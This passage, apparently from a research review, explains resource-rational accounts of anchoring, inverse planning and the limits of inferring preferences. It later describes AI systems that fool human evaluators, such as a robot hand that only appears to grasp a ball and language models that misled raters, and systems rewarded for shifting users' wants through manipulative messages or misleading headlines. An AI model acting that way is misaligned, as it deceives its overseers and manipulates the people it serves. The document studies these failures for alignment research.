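Suppose the woman can either do whatever the adviser says or work out the odds first. If her prior is 10%, a warning raises it to 31%, which is above her switching point of 25%, so she goes to the doctor whether or not she calculates. If her prior is 5%, a warning raises it only to 17%, and calculating saves her 0.30 by keeping her at home. If a visit takes up a four-hour morning and the lost time is its only drawback, that saving equals about 70 minutes. She should therefore do the arithmetic if it takes ten minutes, but not if it takes all afternoon. A psychologist who saw her follow the warning without calculating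 might record base-rate neglect, even when calculating would have taken more time than it saved.

Working out the best way to make each decision would take more thought than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and development have solved most of these problems in advance and left people with simple rules. One is satisficing, Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. For example, someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 may take the second without looking at the rest if its payoffs are all between $5.50 and $9.75. Satisficing is the best available rule for some problems where information takes time or effort to gather.

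Limited attention has similar effects. Consumers may fail to cut their spending as their bank balance falls, even though they could check it for free. In a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix, a person attends only to the few facts that matter most to the decision and fills in default values for the others. A woman skimming a long reply might take in "may be malignant" and assume a default false-alarm rate, perhaps zero. People also tend to think about only a few possible outcomes, often the best and the worst, which may be why some fear flying and others buy lottery tickets. This tendency would explain part of what prospect theory describes.

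People don't always make the best use of their resources, however. Lieder and Griffiths cite evidence that when people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they gather more information than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

The method appeals to forecasters mainly because it can predict behaviour in situations that nobody has studied yet. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) points out that engineers can treat choosing what to think about next as a sequence of decisions, and solve it with the tools they use to plan a robot's movements. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), recent proposals in AI safety have taken up resource rationality because the people AI systems should serve have limited minds and may not even have rational preferences.

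### Anchoring as adjustment stopped early

In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, even though the number had no bearing on the answer. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number they saw, called the anchor, and don't adjust far enough from it.

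Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, derived this behaviour from the cost of thinking, and Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, developed the model further. A person starts at the anchor and considers one small random change at a time. She always accepts a change that makes the estimate more plausible given what she knows, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less plausible. After enough steps, her starting point would no longer matter. But each step takes time, and the bias shrinks by roughly the same proportion at every step, so later steps help less than early ones:

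bias left after t steps ≈ (anchor − correct value) × r^t

total cost = expected error after t steps + c × t

Here r is the share of the bias that remains after each step, and c is the penalty for taking a step. The total is lowest when the penalty for one more step would exceed its benefit, and some bias still remains at that point.

Suppose the woman's belief about her mole moves this way from 10% towards the 31% that the warning supports. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and she considers the effort of a step as bad as an error of 2 percentage points. The first four steps gain 4.2, 3.4, 2.7 and 2.2 points. A fifth would gain only 1.7, so she stops at about 22%. Her chance of visiting the doctor is then 45%, compared with 61% if she had reached 31%. If each step took half the effort, she would take seven and reach about 27%, which is past her switching point.

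The model fits much of what experimenters had already found. Time pressure, mental load and alcohol make people adjust less, and people who know little about a quantity anchor more strongly. Paying people for accuracy reduced anchoring when they came up with their own anchor but usually not when the experimenter supplied it, which had been a puzzle. Later experiments suggested that payments help if people know in which direction to adjust. The 2017 paper applies the same model to both kinds of anchor and reports that it accounts for ten such findings.

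### The objection that costs can explain anything

A critic could reply that we can make almost any behaviour look sensible by choosing how much effort to assume thinking takes. If the woman ignores a warning, we can say that reading it was too much effort, and if she agonises for a week, we can say that she finds thinking easy. The 2017 model has some of this flexibility. For each experiment, the researchers used the results to estimate the size of the adjustment steps and the penalty for time spent thinking. Where an experiment offered different payments for accuracy, they estimated a separate time penalty for each payment. In Lieder and Griffiths's method, modellers also revise their assumptions about the mind when predictions fail, then try again.

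Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, accepts the analysis as a method for researchers but objects that it sometimes turns into a separate claim, that people really are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths had written that it was too early to know how resource-rational people are, and in their reply to the commentaries they again describe the analysis as an advance in method. That answers Rahnev's objection, but a forecaster still has to find out how much time, memory and attention people's thinking takes.

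The better reply is to set the penalties for time and error in advance and test whether people respond as the model predicts. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018) had people predict when a commuter's bus would leave, given the timetable, the time he reached the stop and examples of past delays. Participants lost 30 points for each second they took in some rounds and 10 points for each unit of error in others, while in the rest both penalties or neither applied. The researchers analysed 24 participants, after excluding six who had misunderstood the task. Participants seemed to start from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and move part of the way towards the true delay.

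| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 44% of the way | 58% of the way |
| Time costs points | 20% of the way | 43% of the way |

People adjusted less when they were charged for time and more when they were charged for errors, as the model had predicted. The amount of adjustment in any one condition is harder to interpret, because the buses were partly unpredictable and even a perfect forecaster could not have adjusted 100% of the way. The differences between conditions are better evidence, since the buses were equally unpredictable in all of them. The researchers also had to infer the starting point, or anchor, from the answers. In a second experiment they supplied the anchor and found the same effects of time and error costs.

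A fixed limit can also be worth including in a model because it predicts several biases at once. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a model in which a person draws mental samples before settling on a belief. The model predicts that a person who draws few samples will repeat their previous answer in one kind of task and stay too close to an outside anchor in another.

Other findings about anchoring fit less well. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no evidence of adjustment in the standard procedure, so some anchoring may have another cause. Sleepiness should make thinking harder, yet *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that waking people at night did not increase anchoring. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (Teovanović, 2019) found that intelligence, reflectiveness and personality explained only a small part of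 how strongly people anchor, although among the more reflective participants, the more intelligent ones anchored less. A forecaster can reasonably expect people to adjust less when time is short, but has much weaker grounds for predicting who will adjust least.

### A user who forgets

Suppose there is a 50% chance that, by the time the clinic opens, the woman has forgotten the adviser's warning and gone back to her earlier belief of 10%. Her chance of visiting is 61% if she remembers and 23% if she forgets, so the overall chance falls from 61% to 42%. Reminding her that the adviser flagged the mole would bring it back to 61%. If she forgets things within minutes, it would be more useful to tell her to ring the clinic now.

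*More Than Irrational*, by Zhu, Katt and Kaski, builds an assistant that chooses between these two kinds of help. The paper belongs to a line of work called computational rationality, which explains odd behaviour as the best that a limited mind can do and is closely related to resource-rational analysis. The simulated user's memory of what it has seen decays. At every step the user works out its beliefs afresh from whatever remains, so losing a memory changes every belief that depended on it. The user then acts on its beliefs by the noisy-rational rule.

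The test is a small T-shaped maze. The user can step into a side room to see an object, such as a ball, and earns a reward for then walking to the arm of the maze that holds the same object. At each step, the user has a fixed chance of forgetting each stored sighting of the object. A user with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. When the chance of forgetting is 40%, the user stays to look for longer, and when it is 70%, the user goes back to look again after forgetting. A user that forgets everything immediately guesses without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory would attribute the second trip to the room to random error.

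To infer the user's forgetting rate, the assistant keeps a list of possible rates and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the user currently remembers. After each of the user's moves, it calculates how likely that move was under each guess and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it best. This method, called nested particle filtering, estimates the forgetting rate and the user's current belief together.

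The researchers tested rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 moves and was below 0.01 after 100. Early on, the assistant could not easily tell a rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6, because users with those two rates often behave alike.

In a further test, the assistant could stay silent, remind the user of something the user had seen, or, for a larger penalty, tell the user which arm to choose. It learned to stay silent when the user's forgetting rate was 0.3 or less. At rates between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and some direct advice, often just before the user had to choose. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on direct advice, since those users would probably forget a reminder before they could use it.

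All the users in these tests were simulated, and they followed the same kind of memory model that the assistant assumed, so the results show that the method can recover a forgetting rate when its assumptions are true. Both the user and the assistant knew how the maze worked, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification, and the assistant also knew where the goal was. The researchers say that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. They also decided in advance that users would always believe a reminder and would follow direct advice only when unsure what to do, whereas a real patient might doubt both.

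The appendix reports that inference was least accurate at the highest tested value of the consistency parameter. This result is hard to interpret because the main text defines the parameter so that higher values make choices less random, while the appendix describes higher values as more random.

The simulated users also plan for their own forgetfulness. The user with a 70% chance of forgetting goes back to look again because it has learned a strategy suited to a poor memory. Real people, though, may overrate their memories. A forgetful woman who is sure she will remember to ring the clinic writes nothing down, and an assistant that expected forgetful people to take notes would wrongly conclude that her memory was good.

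## Working out what people want from their choices and feedback

Suppose an assistant reminds the woman with the mole to ring the clinic, and she still doesn't ring. She may have forgotten again, doubt the warning, or dread the visit so much that she would rather take the risk. Another reminder would help only if she forgot. To predict how she will respond to the next message, the assistant has to work out which explanation is right, using only what she does and says.

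### Inverse planning

A series of actions usually reveals more than a single refusal. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed that people work out each other's goals by assuming that others act fairly rationally within the limits of their surroundings, then reasoning backward from their actions. They developed the idea in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), and "inverse planning" is now a common name for the method. It uses Bayes' rule, as in the first section's formula for inverse inference. A choice rule, usually noisy-rational choice, gives the probability that a person with a particular goal would take each step.

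Suppose the woman leaves her house, and a neighbour thinks she is equally likely to be going to the clinic, on the left, or to a café, on the right. A block in the wrong direction adds two blocks to her walk, one there and one back. If each block lowers her utility by 1 unit and her consistency parameter is 1, she has an 88% chance of turning towards the place she wants. When she turns left, the neighbour should therefore be 88% confident that she is going to the clinic. If she continues left for a second block, that confidence should rise to 98%.

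The neighbour can use the inferred goal to predict what she will do when circumstances change. If workmen close the road on the left, a neighbour who has inferred that she wants to reach the clinic will expect her to go right and walk around the block, while one who has only noticed that she turns left can't predict her route. Baker and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simple animated world, using a model that inferred a character's goal and predicted how the character would act in new situations.

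### False beliefs and weak self-control

The neighbour's calculation assumes that the woman knows where the clinic is and that any mistakes she makes are random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, dropped both assumptions by adding the person's beliefs and biases to the unknowns:

P(wants, beliefs, biases | actions) ∝ P(actions | wants, beliefs, biases) × P(wants, beliefs, biases)

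The main bias they study is hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give much less weight to anything that isn't immediate. In a simple version, an outcome d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to them. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but will switch to the $100 when the 30th day comes.

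This could explain why someone books a doctor's appointment and then cancels it. Suppose the woman trusts the warning, so that a visit has a downside of 1 for her and prevents an expected loss of 1.23, a benefit she feels a day later. A week ahead, the downside counts as 0.125 and the benefit as 0.137, so she books. On the morning of the appointment, the downside counts in full and the benefit only as 0.62, so she cancels. An observer who attributed the cancellation to random error would expect her to keep most of her later appointments, but she would probably cancel those too.

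Evans and colleagues distinguish between naive people, who do not foresee that they will change their minds, and sophisticated people, who do. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would probably have gone to another branch of the shop that was closer to where she started. Her route makes more sense if she is naive and likes the café somewhat more than the doughnut shop. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the café.

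The researchers checked their model's inferences against those of ordinary people. When 120 participants knew that the walkers had accurate information and had usually gone to the café before, they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, without this background, wrote their own explanations. For Alice, they suggested that she didn't know about the closer shop, that she preferred the one she went to, or that she gave in to temptation. The model's three most plausible explanations were the same.

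In the last experiment, 50 people saw one walker choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, by the long route. A model that assumes no self-control problems implies that the walker prefers doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability to a preference for the café, and 54% of the participants thought the walker preferred the café. The 54% figure has a margin of 7 points either way, so it is compatible with an even split and is only weak evidence that most people think the walker prefers the café. It suggests that many people don't simply count choices. Agreement between the model and the participants doesn't show that either is right about what a real walker wants, and Evans and colleagues say that future work needs a better standard than human judgement.

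### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

Once a model allows for errors, it can explain the same behaviour in many ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem remains even for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. Suppose the woman goes to the doctor whenever a visit lowers her risk by enough to be worth the trouble. Here are two explanations:

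- She wants to be healthy, and always picks the option that best serves what she wants.
- She wants to be ill, and always picks the option that worst serves what she wants.

Both predict the same behaviour everywhere, so no further observation of her choices could rule either of them out. In the equation B(p) = b from the first section, the observer knows the behaviour b and has to find both the preferences p and the process B that turns them into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any preferences, some process connects the two. This is true because a process can always produce the observed behaviour, whatever the preferences are.

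An AI system acting for this person would have no safe policy if it assumed nothing about her rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, for any policy, she could have preferences under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, does not reliably reveal what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both a person's preferences and how she turns them into choices. The program for the woman who wants to be ill is hardly longer than the one for the woman who wants to be healthy, since it only has to reverse the sign of her preferences and reverse it back when she chooses. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, such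 as that she wants nothing and follows a fixed script, or that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment and so never makes a mistake.

A realistic explanation would probably need a longer program. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is less secure than the rest, because Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. The whole argument about simplicity also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest.

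The two explanations of the woman's behaviour lead to identical forecasts, so someone who only wants to predict whether she will visit the doctor doesn't need to choose between them. An assistant meant to help her does need to choose, because the two explanations call for opposite recommendations. A forecaster with limited data may also need to choose, because some explanations that fit the data so far, such as random error and weak self-control after one cancelled appointment, lead to different predictions later. More data can distinguish between these.

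### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. What Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" describe which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope researchers can find a small set of these assumptions and infer the rest from data.

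Evans and colleagues' model already contains assumptions of this kind. It allows for people who are misinformed, tempted or inconsistent, but not for people who systematically choose what they like least, so it excludes the possibility that Alice might hate both doughnuts and vegetables. Most people would accept this restriction, but finer judgements are harder to agree on. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI system that adopted one group's judgements would treat some people's considered choices as mistakes.

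Resource-rational analysis, which explains errors by the time and effort that thinking takes, could supply better-supported assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann take the idea seriously but think it would be extremely hard to apply. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they think is clearly false. This second objection seems weaker against studies like the bus experiment, where the researchers set the goals and measured the effect of charging participants for time and errors.

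Evidence about how a person reached a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. He is unlikely to have it, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. For a human, we would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

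We could also ask people what they want. Evans and colleagues mention smokers who smoke every day, wish to quit and regret their behaviour. A model could predict their smoking accurately and still be wrong about what they value. Their regret is good evidence that they want to stop if people who express regret usually mean it. This is another assumption about psychology, though a fairly safe one.

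### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

If every inference about wants depends on assumptions, it matters how accurate those assumptions are. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that small, deliberately constructed biases in behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred wants. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred wants is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They checked their theory in control tasks with simulated and human data.

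In the mole example, an error about what users believe can lead to a proportional error about what they want. In the last section, users who suspected that the adviser warns everybody put their risk at 14%, and 30% of them saw a doctor. Their true cost for a visit was 1. Suppose an observer knows their consistency parameter and how bad they consider an untreated cancer, but wrongly assumes that they put their risk at 31%. To explain why so few of them go, the observer has to infer a cost of about 1.66. Each percentage point of error in the assumed belief adds 0.04 to the inferred cost.

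Even a proportional error can lead to bad advice. With a visit cost of 1.66, seeing a doctor would be worth it only if the chance of cancer were above 41%. An assistant that used this threshold would advise a user with a 31% risk to stay at home, even though the visit is worth it given the user's own costs.

A tiny difference in behaviour could also produce a large error in the inferred preference. Under noisy-rational choice with a consistency parameter of 2, a person who picks the worse of two options once in 1,000 times considers it worse by about 3.5 units. If they pick it once in a million times, the gap is about 6.9 units. The two rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a few accidental choices could halve the inferred gap. The gap grows without limit as the choice becomes rarer.

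*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations comparing a learner that had the correct model of a person's irrationality with one that always assumed noisy-rational choice. That assumption harmed the inferences far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a walker heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a bigger one at the top. A learner that assumes the walker can see both rewards concludes that the bottom one must be nearly as good as the top one, or better.

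Irrationality sometimes made preferences easier to infer when the learner knew what kind it was. For example, if a woman always chooses what she prefers and goes to the doctor every time, we learn only that she prefers to go. If she makes random errors and goes 61% of the time, we can also work out how strongly she prefers it, as long as we know her consistency parameter.

### Evaluators rate what they think happened

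When people rate an AI system's behaviour, their ratings depend on both what they want and what they believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using ratings from evaluators who watched it on video. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked as if it was holding the ball. The evaluators approved, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour. The paper also cites later cases in which language models misled evaluators who lacked time or expertise into thinking that answers and programs were better than they were.

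One proposal is to model what the evaluator thinks the AI did. A trainer who knows that the evaluator thought the grasp succeeded can attribute the high rating to grasping, and reward real grasps from then on. This could help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer fully judge.

In an earlier paper, Lang and colleagues (2024) represented the evaluator's belief as a probability for every sequence of events that might have happened. They showed in small theoretical examples that modelling such beliefs can help a trainer learn from feedback. They also described how, when the trainer ignores the evaluator's limited view, the AI may learn to make its work look better than it is, or to put effort into impressing the evaluator that would be better spent on the task.

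Lang and Forré think it is unrealistic that people have probabilities for whole sequences of events, and that nobody could write them all down. In their newer model, an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball and how smoothly it moved. Each feature has a strength, which is how far it is present, and a value, which is how much the evaluator likes it:

rating = sum of (believed strength × value) over all features

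true worth = sum of (actual strength × value) over all features

Both lines use the same values, so the rating can differ from the true worth only if the evaluator is mistaken about the features.

Suppose an evaluator watches two videos of the hand, and each feature is either fully present (strength 1) or absent (strength 0).

| | What the hand did | What the evaluator believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
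| Video 1 | Moved smoothly and stopped in front of the ball | It grasped the ball and moved smoothly | 3 |
| Video 2 | Grasped the ball with a jerky movement | It grasped the ball with a jerky movement | 2 |

The first rating shows only that the two values add up to 3. The second shows that a grasp is worth 2, so smooth movement must be worth 1. The trainer can then infer that the first video, in which the hand moved smoothly but missed the ball, is really worth 1. A trainer who treated the ratings as true values would have rewarded the miss more than the real grasp.

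### When the ratings leave a value open

Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" to mean the uncertainty that remains after all the ratings. More precisely, it is the set of possible differences between the true worth of the AI's behaviour and any other account of its worth that would produce the same ratings. With only the first video, which gives a total of 3, a grasp could be worth 2 and smooth movement 1, but they could also be worth 5 and −2, in which case the trainer should prefer a jerky hand. A hundred more videos in which the evaluator believes she sees a smooth grasp would not help, because each would give the same total.

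A belief model is complete if the ambiguity disappears. This always happens if the trainer can start with the combinations of features that the evaluator believes she has seen and, by adding and subtracting them, build every combination that the AI can produce. In the example, subtracting a jerky grasp from a smooth grasp leaves only smooth movement, and subtracting their ratings gives its value, 3 − 2 = 1. Completeness doesn't always require a separate value for every feature. If the hand could never grasp without moving smoothly or move smoothly without grasping, the trainer would need only the sum of the two values.

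In a larger example from the paper, someone wants to write stories for a particular child and knows that children care about four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The child rates four stories with different amounts of these features at −3, 1, 0 and 4. Only one set of preferences fits these ratings. The child likes non-linear storytelling (2) and scariness (1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2). If the writer already knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, ratings of three stories would have been enough.

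In another example, an evaluator rates pieces of computer code, one of which has a security flaw that she doesn't notice. If she never believes she has seen a flaw, the trainer can't learn from her ratings how much she dislikes flaws, and could infer values that reward them but still fit every rating she gave. Adding a piece of code with a flaw that she does notice solves the problem, even though she still misses the other one. Evaluators can therefore make mistakes about particular cases without ruining the inference, but they need to notice each kind of flaw at least some of the time.

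These results assume that the trainer knows what the evaluator believed about each video. Suppose she was only half convinced that the hand grasped the ball in the first video, making the believed strength 0.5. Then smooth movement would have to be worth 2 to explain her rating of 3, and a trainer who assumed she was certain would infer only half that value. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too. An evaluator who wants a grasp and thinks she saw one gives the same rating as an evaluator who knows the hand missed and prefers a miss. To tell these two cases apart, the trainer needs information about the evaluator's beliefs beyond the rating itself.

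### Covering the evaluator's model

In practice, nobody has a list of the features an evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model would work just as well. They answer that one model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of ratings and true worth that the other can produce.

Suppose the evaluator cares only about whether the hand grasps the ball and moves smoothly, but the trainer's model has separate features for grasps from the left and from the right. The trainer's model still covers the evaluator's, because it can give both kinds of grasp a value of 2. A model with no information about grasping could not cover the evaluator's model.

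A covering model can leave more uncertainty than the original, but never less. If every grasp the evaluator sees comes from the left, the trainer cannot work out from her ratings what a grasp from the right is worth. The trainer could fix this by assuming that the side makes no difference. The model would then be complete again, and would still cover the evaluator's model if she is indifferent to the side. Lang and Forré prove that if a covering model is complete, any values that reproduce the evaluator's ratings also give the true worth of everything the AI can do, so the trainer does not have to find out which features she uses.

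The main illustration is a square of four cells with a button in one cell and a hand that can move around and press. The evaluator watches from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower one. She doesn't care how the scene is rotated or mirrored, and distinguishes only whether the hand is on the button, next to it or diagonally opposite. The trainer's model treats all 16 arrangements of the hand and the button as different. If it also assumes that rotated and mirrored scenes have the same value, it covers the evaluator's model and is complete. Without that assumption, pressing in one arrangement could be worth 1 and pressing in its upside-down mirror image −1. These values would cancel out in her ratings, because she can't tell the two arrangements apart.

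### Building such a model from a foundation model

Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a foundation model, a large AI system trained on very broad data. The numbers its network computes when processing an input would serve as feature strengths. A trainer could not interpret most of these numbers, but the theory requires only that some weighted sums of them match the evaluator's features. Lang and Forré think this is plausible for a capable enough model, because researchers have found many human concepts represented this way inside language models.

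The method needs two versions of the foundation model. The first is given what the evaluator saw and should reproduce her misunderstandings of it. The trainer finds the weights that best predict her ratings from this version's internal numbers. The second is given everything the AI did and represents it correctly. The trainer applies the same weights to the second version's internal numbers to estimate how good the behaviour really was, and trains the AI on this estimate.

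The first version is simple to build if the evaluator's only problem is missing information, as with the robot hand. The trainer can use the same foundation model for both steps and give it only the evaluator's video while fitting the weights. Ordinary training on human ratings can fail here because the system being trained may have more information than the evaluator had. It then learns that she gave a high rating to a hand that missed the ball.

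If the evaluator sees everything but doesn't understand it, the foundation model has to imitate her misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. Evaluators often only say which of two behaviours they prefer, and the mathematical guarantee for numerical ratings may not hold in that case.

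The paper does not test any of this, and Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary. They suggest starting with artificial evaluators whose features and beliefs the experimenters know. The experimenters could then calculate the ambiguity in advance and compare it with the results.

They consider imitating the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part. A model that can write like a particular person may not represent the world as that person does. Researchers have sometimes been able to tell from a language model's internal numbers that a statement was true even though the model wrote that it was false. A model instructed to think like the evaluator might therefore write that the hand had grasped the ball while its internal numbers still represented a miss. The trainer would then attach the high rating to the miss, which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

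## Predicting wants that communication itself changes

An AI system's messages can change what people want as well as what they believe, but inverse inference estimates the wants a person already has. For example, a trainer who infers that an evaluator values a grasp at 2 expects her to value it at 2 tomorrow.

Some messages change what a person believes without changing what she wants. The mole warning raised the woman's estimate of her risk, but she minded a visit to the doctor and an untreated cancer as much as before. Other messages make a person form a new want. Suppose the doctor finds the mole harmless, and the adviser asks whether the woman would like it removed anyway. If she has never compared a mole with a small scar, she has to decide on the spot, and her answer may depend on whether the question mentions the scar. Messages can also replace one want with another. The woman used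 to prefer the doctor to the adviser, but after months of friendly skin reports from the adviser, she may come to prefer the adviser.

How to forecast a person's wants depends on how an AI adviser's messages affect them. If a message only informs her, an earlier estimate of her wants still works. If she forms the want while answering the adviser's question, the forecaster has to know how the adviser will phrase it. If the messages are replacing one want with another, the earlier estimate is out of date, and the new want depends partly on what the adviser says next. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule as a benchmark for how far a message should move a belief, but they have no comparable benchmark for what a person should want after reading it.

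### Preferences that depend on the question

The classic evidence that people form preferences while answering comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets. One bet in each pair was more likely to win, and the other offered a bigger prize. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) quote one of the pairs:

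- a 97% chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1
- a 31% chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50

The first bet is worth $3.85 on average and the second about $3.93. Participants chose which bet they would rather play, and later priced each one separately. People who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

One student chose three times between the same two bets, and each time he preferred a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points to an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600. He then priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550 points, and the safer one at 400 each time. Counting possible losses, both bets were worth about 385 points on average. In the interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, he said he was satisfied with his prices and his choices.

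Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to anchoring. Someone setting a price for a bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, so the size of the prize has the most influence on the price. Someone choosing between two bets has no natural starting point. Their *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

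Theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking will produce the same ranking. Yet people may choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, argues from such reversals that people often construct their preferences while answering. People still have some settled wants. Nobody would reverse a preference for $16 over $4, and the bets in each pair were close in value. When a choice is close, a forecaster who knows only what someone chose may predict the wrong price.

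### A model in which wants can change

The usual mathematical model of planning, the Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and a single reward function that scores every step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward function with a set of them. θ labels the one a person has at the moment, and it covers everything that affects how they judge events, including beliefs and emotions.

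P(next situation, next θ | situation, θ, action)

score of a step = R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

In the first line, the system's actions can change θ. In the second, the score for a step can depend on θ, and the mathematics does not determine which θ to use. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could come to have.

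In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects to the first one and scores it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at each step breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three. Bob would originally want the system never to show him such material, but once converted he would want to see it every time.

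### Whose wants count

Suppose the woman can have her skin checked each month by her doctor or by the adviser's paid scanning service. At first, she values the doctor's check at 2 and the scan at 1. After a series of messages from the adviser, she values the doctor's check at 1 and the scan at 3, and switches to the scan. The switch is a loss of 1 by her original wants and a gain of 2 by her later ones.

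A system's incentives depend on which wants its designers use to score it. If the adviser leaves her alone for four months, her wants stay the same and she sees the doctor four times. If it sends the messages during the first month, she sees the doctor once and then buys three scans over the same period.

| Wants used for scoring | Total if left alone | Total with the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Her first wants | 8 | 5 |
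| Her wants at each moment | 8 | 11 |
| Her final wants | 8 | 10 |
| Her wants on reflection, if they match her first wants | 8 | 5 |
| Her wants on reflection, if they match her later wants | 4 | 10 |

Scoring by first wants gives the adviser no reason to send the messages, but it also rewards the adviser for holding people to wants they might have outgrown. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, developers fit a therapy chatbot to what Charlie wants now, while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

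A system judged by a person's initial wants can even be rewarded for changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

Scoring a system by what she wants at each moment rewards it for giving people wants that are easier to satisfy, though it seems respectful because each month counts as she experiences it. Carroll and colleagues argue that developers come close to this standard when they train recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees, to maximize clicks over time.

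A system that plans further ahead can have more reason to influence people. Suppose the messages annoy the woman so much that her score for the first month is 4 lower. Over four months, the total would be 7 with the messages and 8 without them. Over six months, it would be 13 with them and 12 without. For a simple class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that if changed wants bring a higher average score in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change them.

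Limiting a system to planning one step ahead does not reliably prevent it from misleading users. Misleading headlines attract clicks now but reduce users' trust in the site later, so such a system may choose them when one that plans further ahead would not.

Judging an AI system by people's final wants gives it the most freedom to influence them, because objections they have since dropped are ignored. In another example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse her later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that it is easier to soothe her worries about her health. She keeps eating badly and ends up truly satisfied. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this standard, because evaluators judge a reply after it has affected them.

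Her wants on reflection are what she would want if she were well informed and had time to think. These are probably closest to what most people mean by her real interests, but the table gives opposite answers depending on what she would conclude. Somebody has to decide what that would be, and the adviser's owner would be tempted to say she would want scans.

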